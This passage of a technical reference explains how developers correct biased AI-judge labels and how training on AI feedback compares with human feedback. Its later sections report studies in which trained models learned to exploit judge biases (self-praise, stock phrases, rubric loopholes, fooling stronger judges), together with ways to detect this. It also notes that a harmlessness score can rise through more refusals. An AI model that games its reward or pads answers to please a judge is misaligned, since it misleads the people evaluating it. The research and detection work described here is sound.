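Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested the correction on votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the pairs as the audit sample. The raw verdicts gave biased win rates for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95 percent intervals contained the true win rate in 95 to 99 percent of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to rank models of similar quality.

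### How much human labelling a judge can save

If the developer had ignored the judge and reported the share of good answers among the 200 that people labelled, the margin of error would have been 6.8 points, so the 10,000 AI labels did not make the estimate more precise.

This outcome is common with the basic correction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues calculate when the correction gives a more precise result than the same human labels alone. Even in the most favourable case, where half of the answers are good, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be right more than 85 percent of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on the easier AlpacaEval data.

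A method called PPI++, a refinement of prediction-powered inference, gets more out of the same labels. It starts from the share of good answers that people found in the audit sample and adjusts it:

estimate = human pass rate in the audit sample + λ · (judge's pass rate on all answers − judge's pass rate in the audit sample)

Suppose people pass 57 percent of the audit sample, while the judge passes 60 percent of it and 62 percent of all answers. The audited answers were probably slightly worse than average, so the method raises the estimate. The weight λ, which depends on how informative the judge is, is about 0.7 here, so the corrected estimate is 57 + 0.7 × 2 = 58.4 percent. The margin of error falls to 4.9 points, which would have taken about 390 labels to achieve with people alone.

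PPI++ needs an audit sample from the same set of answers. Suppose the developer reuses an old sample in which half of the answers were good and the judge passed 55 percent. PPI++ then gives 50 + 0.7 × (62 − 55), or about 55 percent. The correct figure is 60 percent, which the basic correction still gives if the judge's error rates haven't changed.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the true labels limits how much any such method can reduce the need for human labels. Even with unlimited AI labels, the audit sample can be at most as informative as a human-labelled sample 1/(1 − ρ²) times its size. In the running example ρ² is about 0.5, so the limit is a sample twice as large.

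Their main result is that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method can save more than half of the human labels. For example, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge grades 90 of those 100 answers correctly. In the best case, the judge rejects all ten wrong answers and ten right ones, so half of its rejections are correct. Then ρ² is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge.

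The limit applies to yes-or-no labels, a random audit sample and methods that give the right answer on average. Dorner and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version for judges that give graded scores. A judge that is much better than the model it evaluates can save more human labels. In their experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and MT-Bench, this happened only when state-of-the-art models judged substantially weaker ones. Developers therefore save least on their newest models, because there may be no available judge as good as those models.

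### When error rates differ between models

When developers compare models, reusing the judge's error rates from one model to correct another's results can make the comparison less accurate. Suppose models A and B both give good answers 60 percent of the time, and the judge passes 90 percent of the good answers from each. It also passes 20 percent of A's bad answers but 40 percent of B's, perhaps because B writes more fluently. The overall pass rates are then 62 percent for A and 70 percent for B. Correcting B's rate with the error rates from A gives (0.70 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 71 percent, while the same correction gives the true 60 percent for A. B's false lead therefore grows from 8 points to 11.

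Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that any method with shared error rates magnifies such a mismatch by 1/J, so a weak judge makes it much worse. He then compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, where the correct answers are known. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95 percent intervals in brackets:

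| Method | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Basic correction, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Basic correction, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate audit samples | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

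In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind Qwen, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, possibly because PPI++ relies almost entirely on the human labels when the judge is this weak, so an unrepresentative audit sample would directly skew the result.

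Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them. This would have exposed the problem in biology but not in maths. The judge's J in maths was 0.40 for one model and 0.52 for the other, a difference that could have been chance, yet the shared correction produced a confident lead for the wrong model. Checking for a difference also requires human labels for every model, which reduces the saving.

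A judge's error rates will often differ between models, because a judge that favours its own style or shares a model's mistakes passes more of that model's bad answers. Dorner and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a judge's own answers serve as the answer key for models that are strictly better than it. A model loses a point each time it corrects one of the judge's mistakes, so the best model comes last. They illustrated this with GPT-4, which was right on 84 percent of MMLU questions, judging Claude Sonnet and hypothetical improved versions of it.

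### Judges with uncertain error rates

A few dozen human labels are too few to estimate a judge's error rates precisely, even with a separate audit sample for each model. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats each rate as unknown but within a plausible range.

Suppose people label 40 answers and find ten failures, and the judge flags eight of those ten and three of the other 30. Of the 11 answers it flagged, 8 were failures, and so were 2 of the 29 it didn't flag. If the judge then flags 30 percent of a much larger set, the estimated failure rate is

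0.30 × 8/11 + 0.70 × 2/29 = 26.6 percent

This is roughly the maximum likelihood estimate, the failure rate that makes all the observed labels most probable. It also implies that the judge catches 82 percent of failures and wrongly flags 11 percent of good answers.

Shen and colleagues add limits on those two rates. They compute a 75 percent credible interval for each from the audit sample, then choose the most probable combination inside both intervals. In this example, the intervals run from 60 to 88 percent for failures caught and from 6 to 19 percent for false alarms. The estimates of 82 and 11 percent are inside these intervals, so the limits don't change them. If the judge had flagged 45 percent of the larger set, the estimate without limits would have been that it catches 90 percent of failures. The method would have capped this rate at 88 percent and adjusted the failure rate to fit.

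The limits make the estimate less erratic but add some bias. If they are too narrow, they can exclude the true rates, and in the paper's analysis of fixed rates, the resulting bias remains no matter how many answers people label. Limits that are too wide have no effect. When failures are rare, an error in the false-alarm rate distorts the estimate most, because nearly all the answers are good and even a small rate produces many false alarms.

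The gains are modest. The method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9 percent, roughly what a developer would get from 10 percent more human labels. A version that groups the answers by the judge's confidence, with separate error rates for each group, lowered it by up to about 30 percent compared with the best alternative, or about what 40 percent more labels would achieve. The largest gains came when human labels were scarce. These figures come from older, fairly small models, such as Alpaca-7B with Llama 3.3 70B as its judge. The theory covers only fixed error rates, not the intervals that the team used in practice.

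### Correcting the training objective

The methods so far correct a summary figure, such as a pass rate. Training uses individual labels, and an audit sample can't show which of the unaudited ones are wrong. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, correct the training loss instead. Their first method builds on direct preference optimization, which needs no reward model:

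corrected loss = loss on all AI labels − (loss on AI labels in the audit sample − loss on human labels in the audit sample)

The part in brackets estimates how far the AI labels distort the loss. If the judge and the human rater agree on an audited pair, the two losses cancel. Suppose they disagree because the judge chose the longer answer, and the model in training currently scores that answer 2 points higher. Under the loss function from the start of this reference, the loss is 0.13 with the AI label and 2.13 with the human one. The correction adds 2 to the loss for this pair, which pushes the model away from the longer answer.

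With 10,000 AI labels and 1,000 audited pairs, each disagreement counts ten times as much as an ordinary AI label because it represents about ten similar unchecked mistakes. This makes a small or unrepresentative audit sample risky. If the audited answers came from a different model, the method also reweights them by how likely the current model is to produce them.

The paper proves an upper limit on how far the trained model falls short of the best one. The limit has a part for the AI labels, which shrinks as their number grows, and a part for the human labels, which is proportional to

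√(ν / n)

where ν is how often the judge and people disagree and n is the number of human labels. A judge that disagrees with people 10 percent of the time instead of 40 percent halves this part, as would four times as many human labels. A third part reflects errors in the reweighting. The proof assumes that human labels reflect the preferences the developer wants, that the model can represent those preferences, and that the audited answers resemble the ones in training. It leaves out the constants, so a developer can't use it to calculate how many human labels to buy.

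A second method estimates how often people would prefer the model's answers, without assuming that each answer has a score. Xia and colleagues prove that this method makes the best possible use of the data, but their proof assumes that the error in the estimated preferences shrinks to zero, which is unlikely if the judge has a lasting bias.

In the main experiments, the team imitated an AI judge by randomly flipping 40 percent of the correct labels, then restored the correct label for a fifth of the pairs. The table gives each trained model's win rate against comparison answers, in percent. The summary and dialogue results are from the lower of two temperatures.

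| Task | Trained on mixed labels | With the correction | Trained on correct labels | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9 | 93.3 | 96.1 | 77% |
| Summaries | 65.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 | 90% |
| Dialogue | 55.3 | 67.1 | 68.0 | 92% |
| Dialogue, labels from a weak AI judge | 72.3 | 79.1 | 83.7 | 60% |

The first three rows are a poor test of the paper's main claim, because random flips are noise, not systematic bias. The last row is more realistic because a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, supplied the AI labels. The correction closed less of the gap in that test. Even there, a larger Qwen model stood in for the human raters and also graded the results.

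These comparisons also leave out a model trained only on the correct fifth of the labels, so we can't tell how much the AI labels added to the human ones. The second method beat its uncorrected version in every test, but a simpler uncorrected alternative did slightly better than the second method on summaries, with a win rate of 73.1 percent compared with 71.7 percent.

### Better prompts, panels and routing

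A developer can also try to improve the judge's verdicts directly. Swapping the order of the answers and controlling for length each address one known bias. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* compared nine debiasing strategies on five judges. The most effective raised agreement with the reference labels by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were small enough to be chance. Even the best combination of judge and strategy, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with the labels on only 71.0 percent of items.

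An audit sample can show what needs fixing in a prompt. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations*, Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues (2026) had three experts label 43 suggestions for improving websites. GPT-5.4 approved 43 percent of the suggestions the experts considered useless. Adding a sentence to the prompt that told GPT-5.4 to be conservative raised its kappa with the experts from 0.40 to 0.48. With 43 items, that gain could easily be chance, and the paper doesn't mention testing the new prompt on fresh items. Switching to GPT-5.5 helped more, giving a kappa of 0.59.

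Google's developer guide *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* recommends 30 to 50 human-rated examples for aligning a judge. These are enough to catch a bad judge but too few to correct its scores. If a judge agrees with people on 85 percent of 40 examples, the margin of error is 11 percentage points.

According to Lagonsin, Google's October guidance also recommends comparing at least two different models and having separate judges score separate criteria, so that polished writing doesn't raise the accuracy score. Like votes among people, panels help only when their members make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each right 80 percent of the time, but 15 percent of the items mislead all three. Even if their other errors are independent, the majority is right only 84 percent of the time, and adding more judges misled by the same items can't raise that above 85 percent.

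Real panels of models may do no better than a single model. *Judging judges*, a blog post by the software company DataRobot, found no accuracy advantage in majority votes among three or five large open models.

Another option, which Miranda and colleagues proposed in 2024, is to send the hard items to people and leave the rest to the judge. Suppose a judge mislabels 35 percent of the items in its least confident fifth and 5 percent of the others, for an overall error rate of 11 percent. If people correctly relabel the least confident fifth, 4 percent of all labels will still be wrong, compared with 8.8 percent if they relabel a random fifth.

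Routing misses the errors that the judge or panel makes confidently, including those that a whole panel shares. The routed items can't serve as the audit sample either. In this example, they would put the judge's error rate at 35 percent, three times the true rate. A developer who routes items also needs a separate random sample of the remaining ones to check for confident errors.

### What the labels cost

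In AlpacaEval's table of evaluators, 1,000 labels cost $300 from people and $13.60 from its GPT-4 judge, a 22-fold difference. Lee, Phatale and colleagues, who compared RLAIF with RLHF, estimated that AI labels were more than ten times cheaper, and the Rwandan health study reported a 75-fold difference. These ratios don't include the cost of an audit.

When measuring a single pass rate, AI labels can cost more than the human labels they replace. In the running example, 10,000 AI labels replaced about 190 extra human ones. At AlpacaEval's prices, the AI labels cost $136, while the human labels would have cost $57. A cheaper judge can reverse this. Soumik's best configuration cost about $0.001 per evaluation, or $10 for the same 10,000 labels. It was also slightly more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4 with the same strategy, which cost about $0.015 per evaluation. Even with a cheaper judge, comparing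 ten models with a separate audit sample of 200 for each would take 2,000 human labels, or $600.

In training, every pair needs a label, so the savings are much larger. Human labels for 10,000 pairs would cost $3,000, while AI labels plus a human-labeled audit sample of 1,000 would cost $436.

### When the human labels are wrong

All these corrections treat the human label as the truth. Lee, Zeng and colleagues state this assumption, and also assume that any disagreement between people has already been settled. If the human raters are biased, the corrected result will have the same bias.

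Correcting an AI judge to match human raters can add a length bias that the judge didn't have. AlpacaEval's crowdworkers chose the longer answer 64 percent of the time. Suppose two models give equally good answers, but one writes longer answers and people prefer them at that same rate. A judge with no length bias would give that model a win rate of 50 percent. The audit would show a 14-point gap, and the correction would raise the win rate to 64 percent.

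Random human mistakes can also bias the correction. If 60 percent of answers are good and people mislabel one answer in five at random, they will call only 56 percent good (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2). A perfect AI judge would report 60 percent, and the correction would lower it to 56. Collecting more human labels with the same error rate would make the developer more certain of the 56 percent figure without bringing it closer to 60.

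Because the audit sample is small, a developer can spend more on each label in it. Several people can label each item without knowing who wrote it, and with enough time to check the facts. When the correct answer can be verified, the developer can use it instead of a human opinion. Dorner and colleagues point out that their mathematics applies to any cheap source of labels, including crowdworkers in place of experts. A developer could therefore audit the crowdworkers in the same way, with a few expert labels, before using the crowdworkers' labels to correct an AI judge.

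## What happens when a model is trained on AI labels

Accurate labels don't guarantee a good model, because training rewards answers that the raters or the AI judge never saw, and it can turn a slight preference in their labels into a strong tendency. Developers therefore also have to check the finished model, ideally by comparing it with one trained the same way on human labels. Lee and colleagues made the best-known comparison of this kind.

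### The comparison by Lee and colleagues

The team trained Google's PaLM 2 Extra-Small on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For each task, they had the much larger PaLM 2 Large label pairs of answers that people had already labelled. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a separate copy of the starting model.

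For the final comparison, people ranked or rated about 2,000 sets of answers, with three raters for each set. The table shows how often they preferred one model's answers to another's. The baseline is the model before reinforcement learning.

| Comparison | Summaries | Adjusted for length | Helpful dialogue | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF over baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
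| RLHF over baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF over RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

Like length-controlled AlpacaEval, the adjustment uses a regression to estimate the win rate for answers of equal length, but it is based on human verdicts. It removed more than half of each model's lead on summaries, but training on AI labels and training on human labels still worked about equally well.

On harmless dialogue, raters judged each answer separately. They rated 64 percent of the baseline's answers harmless, 76 percent of the RLHF model's, and 88 percent of the RLAIF model's. The 12-point gap between RLHF and RLAIF was statistically significant, and adjusting for length didn't reduce it. But this score doesn't measure helpfulness, so a model could also raise it by refusing more requests.

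### Why less accurate labels didn't produce a worse model

The AI labels often differed from the human ones, and the reward models trained on them were worse at predicting new human labels:

| Task | AI labels matching human labels | Accuracy of reward model from human labels | Accuracy of reward model from AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 78.0% | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Helpful dialogue | 69.1% | 76.0% | 67.8% |
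| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 72.1% | 69.7% |

Lee and colleagues compare the 78 percent for summaries with an earlier estimate that people agree with each other on 73 to 77 percent of pairs in that dataset. The comparison favors the judge, because the team measured its agreement only on pairs where the human rater had been confident, and people would probably also agree with each other more often on those pairs.

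The trained models could tie despite these differences because a reward model doesn't have to predict every label to be useful. If both reward models give higher scores to summaries that cover the main points, both train the model towards such summaries, even if they disagree about many close pairs. The accuracy test also favours the human-trained reward model, because the held-out labels come from the same dataset as that model's training labels. Predicting those raters' habits raises its score, even though the final evaluators may not share them.

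Another possibility is that the final test isn't very sensitive to label quality. When the team replaced the large judge with PaLM 2 Extra-Small, agreement with human labels on summaries dropped from 78.0 to 62.7 percent. People still preferred the resulting model to the baseline 68 percent of the time, not significantly less than the 71 percent with the large judge. After the adjustment for length, both figures were 59 percent. A test that hardly distinguishes these two judges could also miss a real difference between AI and human labels.

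A direct comparison between two trained models can be more sensitive. When the same large judge was given two different prompts, its labels matched people's 76.1 percent of the time with the first and 78.0 percent with the second. Evaluators preferred the model trained on the second set of labels in 59 percent of comparisons (55 percent after adjusting for length). But the reward model trained on that second set was less accurate, at 74.2 percent compared with 77.9. A developer therefore can't choose between sources of labels by reward model accuracy alone.

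### What the tie leaves open

People made the final judgement, so the comparison can't reveal a bias they share with the AI judge. If the judge, the original raters and the evaluators all give too much credit to a confident tone, both models will become overconfident, and the win rate between them will still be near 50 percent. A tie therefore shows that people liked the two models about equally, not that AI labels are as unbiased as human ones.

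Length is a likely example. Summaries averaged 132 characters for the baseline, 161 for RLHF and 164 for RLAIF. Human and AI labels both made summaries more than a fifth longer, with only three characters between them. The evaluators tended to prefer longer summaries, though some of the extra length may have been useful, since a longer summary can cover more of the post.

The RLHF model also depended partly on AI feedback. For every trained model, the team picked four versions with high rewards, had a language model compare their answers with the baseline's, and read about a dozen examples before choosing one. Using an AI judge to help select both finished models may have made them more alike.

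The team also compared the kinds of mistakes the models made. In some summaries, the RLHF model invented plausible details, such as the age of a post's author, when the RLAIF model did not. The RLAIF model sometimes wrote less fluently, with run-on sentences. But when people ranked 70 pairs of summaries without knowing which model had written them, the differences in accuracy, coverage and coherence were not significant.

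Combining human and AI labels didn't help. A model trained on both beat the baseline 71 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for one trained on human labels alone in the same test, and evaluators liked the two models about equally. The experiment covered only summaries and simply pooled the two sets of labels.

### Letting the judge score answers during training

Lee and colleagues got some of their best results with direct RLAIF, in which the judge's own scores replace the reward model. With PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the judge, people preferred the trained model's summaries to the baseline's 74 percent of the time. They preferred them to summaries from the model trained on the same judge's preference labels 60 percent of the time, or 56 percent after adjusting for length.

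The team suggests that part of the advantage comes from fresher feedback. A reward model learns from answers that the starting model or other models wrote, and becomes less reliable as the model in training produces answers less like them. A judge that scores every new answer doesn't go out of date in this way. But it also constantly exposes training to the judge's weaknesses, some of which a reward model might not have learned.

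For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting model were exactly the same model, and people still preferred the trained version 66 percent of the time. This suggests that a model can recognise better answers than it usually writes. Direct RLAIF and RLHF were never compared with each other, so direct RLAIF's better results against the baseline don't establish that it beats human feedback.

### Better labels or better examples

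A win over the baseline also depends on how good the baseline is. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback came from training the baseline on poor examples. Many open models first learned to imitate answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained on preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. The improvement might come from training on GPT-4's output, whether that output is labels or answers.

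To test this, the team trained models on the same set of user prompts in different ways. In the usual approach, a model imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10 percent of the prompts, then trained on GPT-4's preference labels for the rest. For most of the models tested, this gave a win rate on AlpacaEval more than 10 points higher than imitating GPT-3.5 on all the prompts. But imitating GPT-4's answers to all the prompts worked as well or better. When GPT-4 provided both the examples and the labels, the labels added little or nothing. The results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

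GPT-4 both gave the labels and graded the results, using the same prompt. Sharma and colleagues expected this to favour training on labels, since the labels reflected the same preferences that GPT-4 would apply as grader. Later work on preference leakage suggests the opposite bias, because a judge favoured models trained on its answers much more than models trained only on its labels. GPT-4 may therefore have overrated the models trained on its answers, and human graders might have seen more benefit from the labels.

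The team also explains why even perfect labels can fail. In a simulation with 100 possible answers, a student's answers ranked around the 40th percentile and a teacher's around the 80th. A perfect judge compared 500,000 pairs of the student's answers. Training on those labels improved the student, but it remained well behind a student that copied the teacher, because the pairs rarely included very good answers. Labels only rank the two answers in a pair, so they are of limited use when both are mediocre.

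These results don't undermine the finding that RLAIF and RLHF tied, because both models started from the same baseline and learned from the same pairs. Lee's helpful dialogue result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the judge must be stronger than the source of the examples, because the judge in that test was the starting model itself. Sharma and colleagues don't extend their argument to human feedback. People who write hurried examples may still recognise a better answer, so their preferences could add something their examples lack.

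### Answers that people prefer but find less satisfactory

Preference tests can also hide a decline in quality. *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to label answers to Chinese and English prompts, then trained a 13-billion-parameter model on the labels. When people checked a sample of 500 pairs per category, the labels were right 78 percent of the time on open questions, but only 56 percent on maths and 48 percent on multiple-choice questions, which is no better than chance.

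About 20 annotators then compared each model's answers to 240 new prompts with the starting model's. They separately judged whether each answer was satisfactory, for which it had to be honest, harmless and helpful.

| Model | Preferred to starting model | Satisfactory answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 62.9% |
| RLAIF, early in training | 51.5% | 62.5% |
| RLAIF, middle | 58.1% | 58.3% |
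| RLAIF, late | 54.4% | 54.6% |
| RLAIF with corrected labels | 56.9% | 65.0% |

Annotators preferred the new model's answers midway through its training but found fewer of them satisfactory. The team attributed most of this preference to better style and more detail in answers that had already been good enough. The added detail also introduced more errors. For instance, when asked for the next line of a classical poem, the trained model added inaccurate commentary on the poem.

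The 4.6-point difference is only 11 answers, so chance could explain it. But satisfaction kept falling as training continued, and the average score on four benchmarks of knowledge, maths and coding dropped from 47.3 to 39.4 after 360 steps. Both declines make it more likely that the difference is real.

For the last row of the table, the team gave the judge the correct answers to maths and multiple-choice questions and had it compare reasoning only among correct answers. Label accuracy rose to about 80 percent in both categories. The share of satisfactory answers rose from 60 percent in the starting model to 75 percent on multiple-choice questions, but stayed at 25 percent on maths. Better labels can stop training from rewarding wrong answers without giving a model the ability to find the right ones.

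This result may not be specific to AI labels, because people also preferred the more detailed but less satisfactory model. Training on their preferences might have had a similar effect, but Li and colleagues did not test this by training a model on human labels. Lee's evaluators also gave only preferences on the summary and helpfulness tasks, so a similar decline could have gone unnoticed there.

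### How training amplifies a bias

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) repeats the rule of thumb that human feedback is "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback is the reverse. If that is right, AI labels have the more dangerous kind of error, because noise and bias affect training very differently.

In the notation of *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), an AI judge's score is the true reward plus a bias term:

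R_AI(x) = R*(x) + δ(x)

If δ is the same for every answer, it does no harm, because a judge that gives every answer an extra point leaves their order unchanged. But when δ is larger for answers with a certain feature, the model can get more reward by producing that feature more often.

The formula for the best possible result of training, which Xia and colleagues also use, shows how far this can go:

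π(y) ∝ π_start(y) · exp( r(y) / β )

Here π_start(y) is the probability that the starting model writes answer y, π(y) is that probability after training, r(y) is the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The exponential matters most because it turns a small difference in reward into a large difference in probability.

Suppose 5 percent of a model's answers open by complimenting the user, and are no better or worse than the rest. If only one of two equally good answers has a compliment, the judge chooses it 55 percent of the time. The reward model learns to score answers with a compliment 0.2 points higher. Lee and colleagues used a slightly different version of the formula, and with their setting, an extra 0.2 points multiplies an answer's odds by exp(19 × 0.2), or about 45. The odds of a compliment rise from 1:19 to 45:19, so about 70 percent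 of answers would open with one. Training usually stops well short of this optimum, so the real change would be smaller. But a preference that few audits would detect in the labels could be obvious in the trained model.

Random errors don't give the model a target like this. They only shrink the gap in reward between better and worse answers, so training still moves in the right direction, and adding the compliment doesn't raise the reward. Random errors can still do damage in a small dataset, where they may happen to correlate with some feature that the reward model then learns.

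Xia and colleagues randomly flipped some training labels, which gives an idea of how much wrong labels reduce the gain from training. On summaries, the starting model already had a win rate of 48 percent. Training with about a third of the labels wrong still improved it, but only about half as much as training on clean labels.

Training will amplify a bias that human raters share, such as a preference for longer answers, just as it amplifies a bias in AI labels. Human raters have an advantage only where their biases differ from person to person and partly cancel out.

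### Adding a known bias to a judge

When a model is trained on an ordinary AI judge's scores, it's hard to tell whether the scores rise because the answers improve or because the model gets better at exploiting the judge's biases. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) solved this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding the bias themselves. One AI judge scored each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A second judge checked for a single feature, and any answer that had it received a bonus of 0.5. The bonus was large, since the team counted an answer as successful if its ordinary score was above 0.5.

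The team trained the small model Qwen3-4B on two tasks, testing four features on each: certain words, a certain format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus. Its total reward kept rising while the score without the bonus levelled off or fell. In the other two runs, it never learned to use the feature, probably because answers containing it were too rare on that task for training to reward them.

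The table shows the models' scores on a benchmark for each task, where higher is better:

| Training | Following instructions | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Rubric judge, no bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for a format | 27.3 | not exploited |
| Bonus for blessings | not exploited | 43.2 |

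Every model that exploited a bonus did worse than the one trained without it, and four of the six did worse than the untrained model. Arena-Hard, a more general benchmark, often did not show this decline. The model that had learned to praise its own instruction-following answers scored 10.5 on it, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's AI judge gave higher scores for the same tricks. A developer who grades a trained model only with another AI judge could mistake a learned bias for an improvement.

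Exploitation began anywhere between step 68 and step 478. It began sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers, because training then reinforced the feature along with the quality. Length and detail are worrying for this reason, since they often accompany good answers. Because exploitation can start late, a short training run can look safe only because it ended before the model began exploiting the bias.

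The experiment gives clearer evidence of amplification than any comparison of ordinary judges could, but it can't measure how strong the effect is with natural biases, which are usually smaller and less clear-cut than a fixed bonus. The "clean" score also came from an AI judge, which has its own biases.

### Training on written rubrics

Rubrics are now a common way to use AI feedback for tasks without a single correct answer. An AI judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion in the rubric, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Splitting a vague judgement into specific ones should leave less room for the judge's taste. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this holds up under training.

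The team, at the data company Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as the reference. Every 25 steps, the team measured what share of the training judge's newly credited criteria all three reference models rejected.

| | Agreement with reference models before training | Wrong share of new credit during training |
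|---|---|---|
| Weak judge, medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Weak judge, science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong judge, medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no trend |
| Strong judge, science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no trend |

Before training, the weak judge wrongly gave credit on only 10.3 percent of medical criteria, which seemed tolerable. But training reinforces whatever earns new reward, including the judge's mistakes, so a much larger share of the credit gained during training was undeserved. Larger versions of the trained model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

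Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. They accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, treated implied points as if they were stated, or gave credit for a related but different point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but the proportions of each kind were almost the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. The errors therefore look like general weaknesses of using a language model to check rubrics, and a panel of several models would probably share them.

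A stronger judge can't make up for a bad rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that, even with the strong judge, reference models using the rubric preferred the trained model 85.8 percent of the time, while those asked only which answer was better preferred the starting model 78.4 percent of the time. Scores for completeness rose by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85.

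The likely cause is that the rubrics put about 90 percent of their weight on things an answer should include. A longer answer has more chances to mention them, and the rubrics included little penalty for errors or padding. This kind of verbosity bias can come from the rubric itself, since a judge could apply every criterion correctly and still reward excessive length. People who wrote or followed the same rubric could cause the same problem. The evidence that quality fell comes entirely from AI judges, although they agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other in comparable studies.

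Models may still learn to exploit better judges, only later. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that judges that reason before answering train better models than judges that don't. But it also reports that, with enough training, a model as small as Llama 3.1 8B learned to write answers that fooled much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1.

A developer can check during training whether the model is learning to exploit the training judge's biases. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes grading the model's answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A constant gap between their scores may only mean that one judge is more lenient, but a widening gap suggests that the model is exploiting the training judge's biases. The method won't catch a bias that both judges share, because their scores would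 rise together.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no second judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compare how probable those answers are with and without the rubric. If training is teaching the model what the rubric asks for, the difference should shrink. In all four main runs, this measure closely followed the score from the reference models, and with the weak judge it stopped improving at around the same time as that score. The training judge's score kept rising, so a developer who relied on it would have trained for too long. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes a way to screen a judge before training for the flaws that a model would exploit.

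### Bias under both sources of labels

None of the rubric experiments included a model trained on human labels, so they show that training amplifies an AI judge's mistakes, but not that human labels would have led to fewer. Xia and colleagues trained models on real human labels for summaries and dialogue, but compared them with models trained on artificial errors. A 2026 review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, still relies on Lee and colleagues for the claim that AI feedback can match human feedback, and treats the effect of a judge's bias on later training as an open question.

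Among these experiments, only Lee's compared models trained on real human labels with models trained on real AI labels for a trait linked to a known bias, the length of their summaries. The difference was three characters, which is mild evidence against AI labels making models more long-winded than human labels do. This evidence comes from a single task and a judge from 2023, and it does not cover self-preference, formatting or agreement with a mistaken user.

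Existing methods could fill this gap. A developer could take a public dataset with human labels, have a current AI judge label the same pairs, and train two models that differ only in those labels. At regular intervals during training, the developer would measure how long each model's answers are, how often they use headings and bullet points, how often they accept a user's false claim, and how many are correct where an answer key exists. If one of the first three measures changed more under AI labels while accuracy stayed the same, that would be direct evidence that AI feedback had added a bias.
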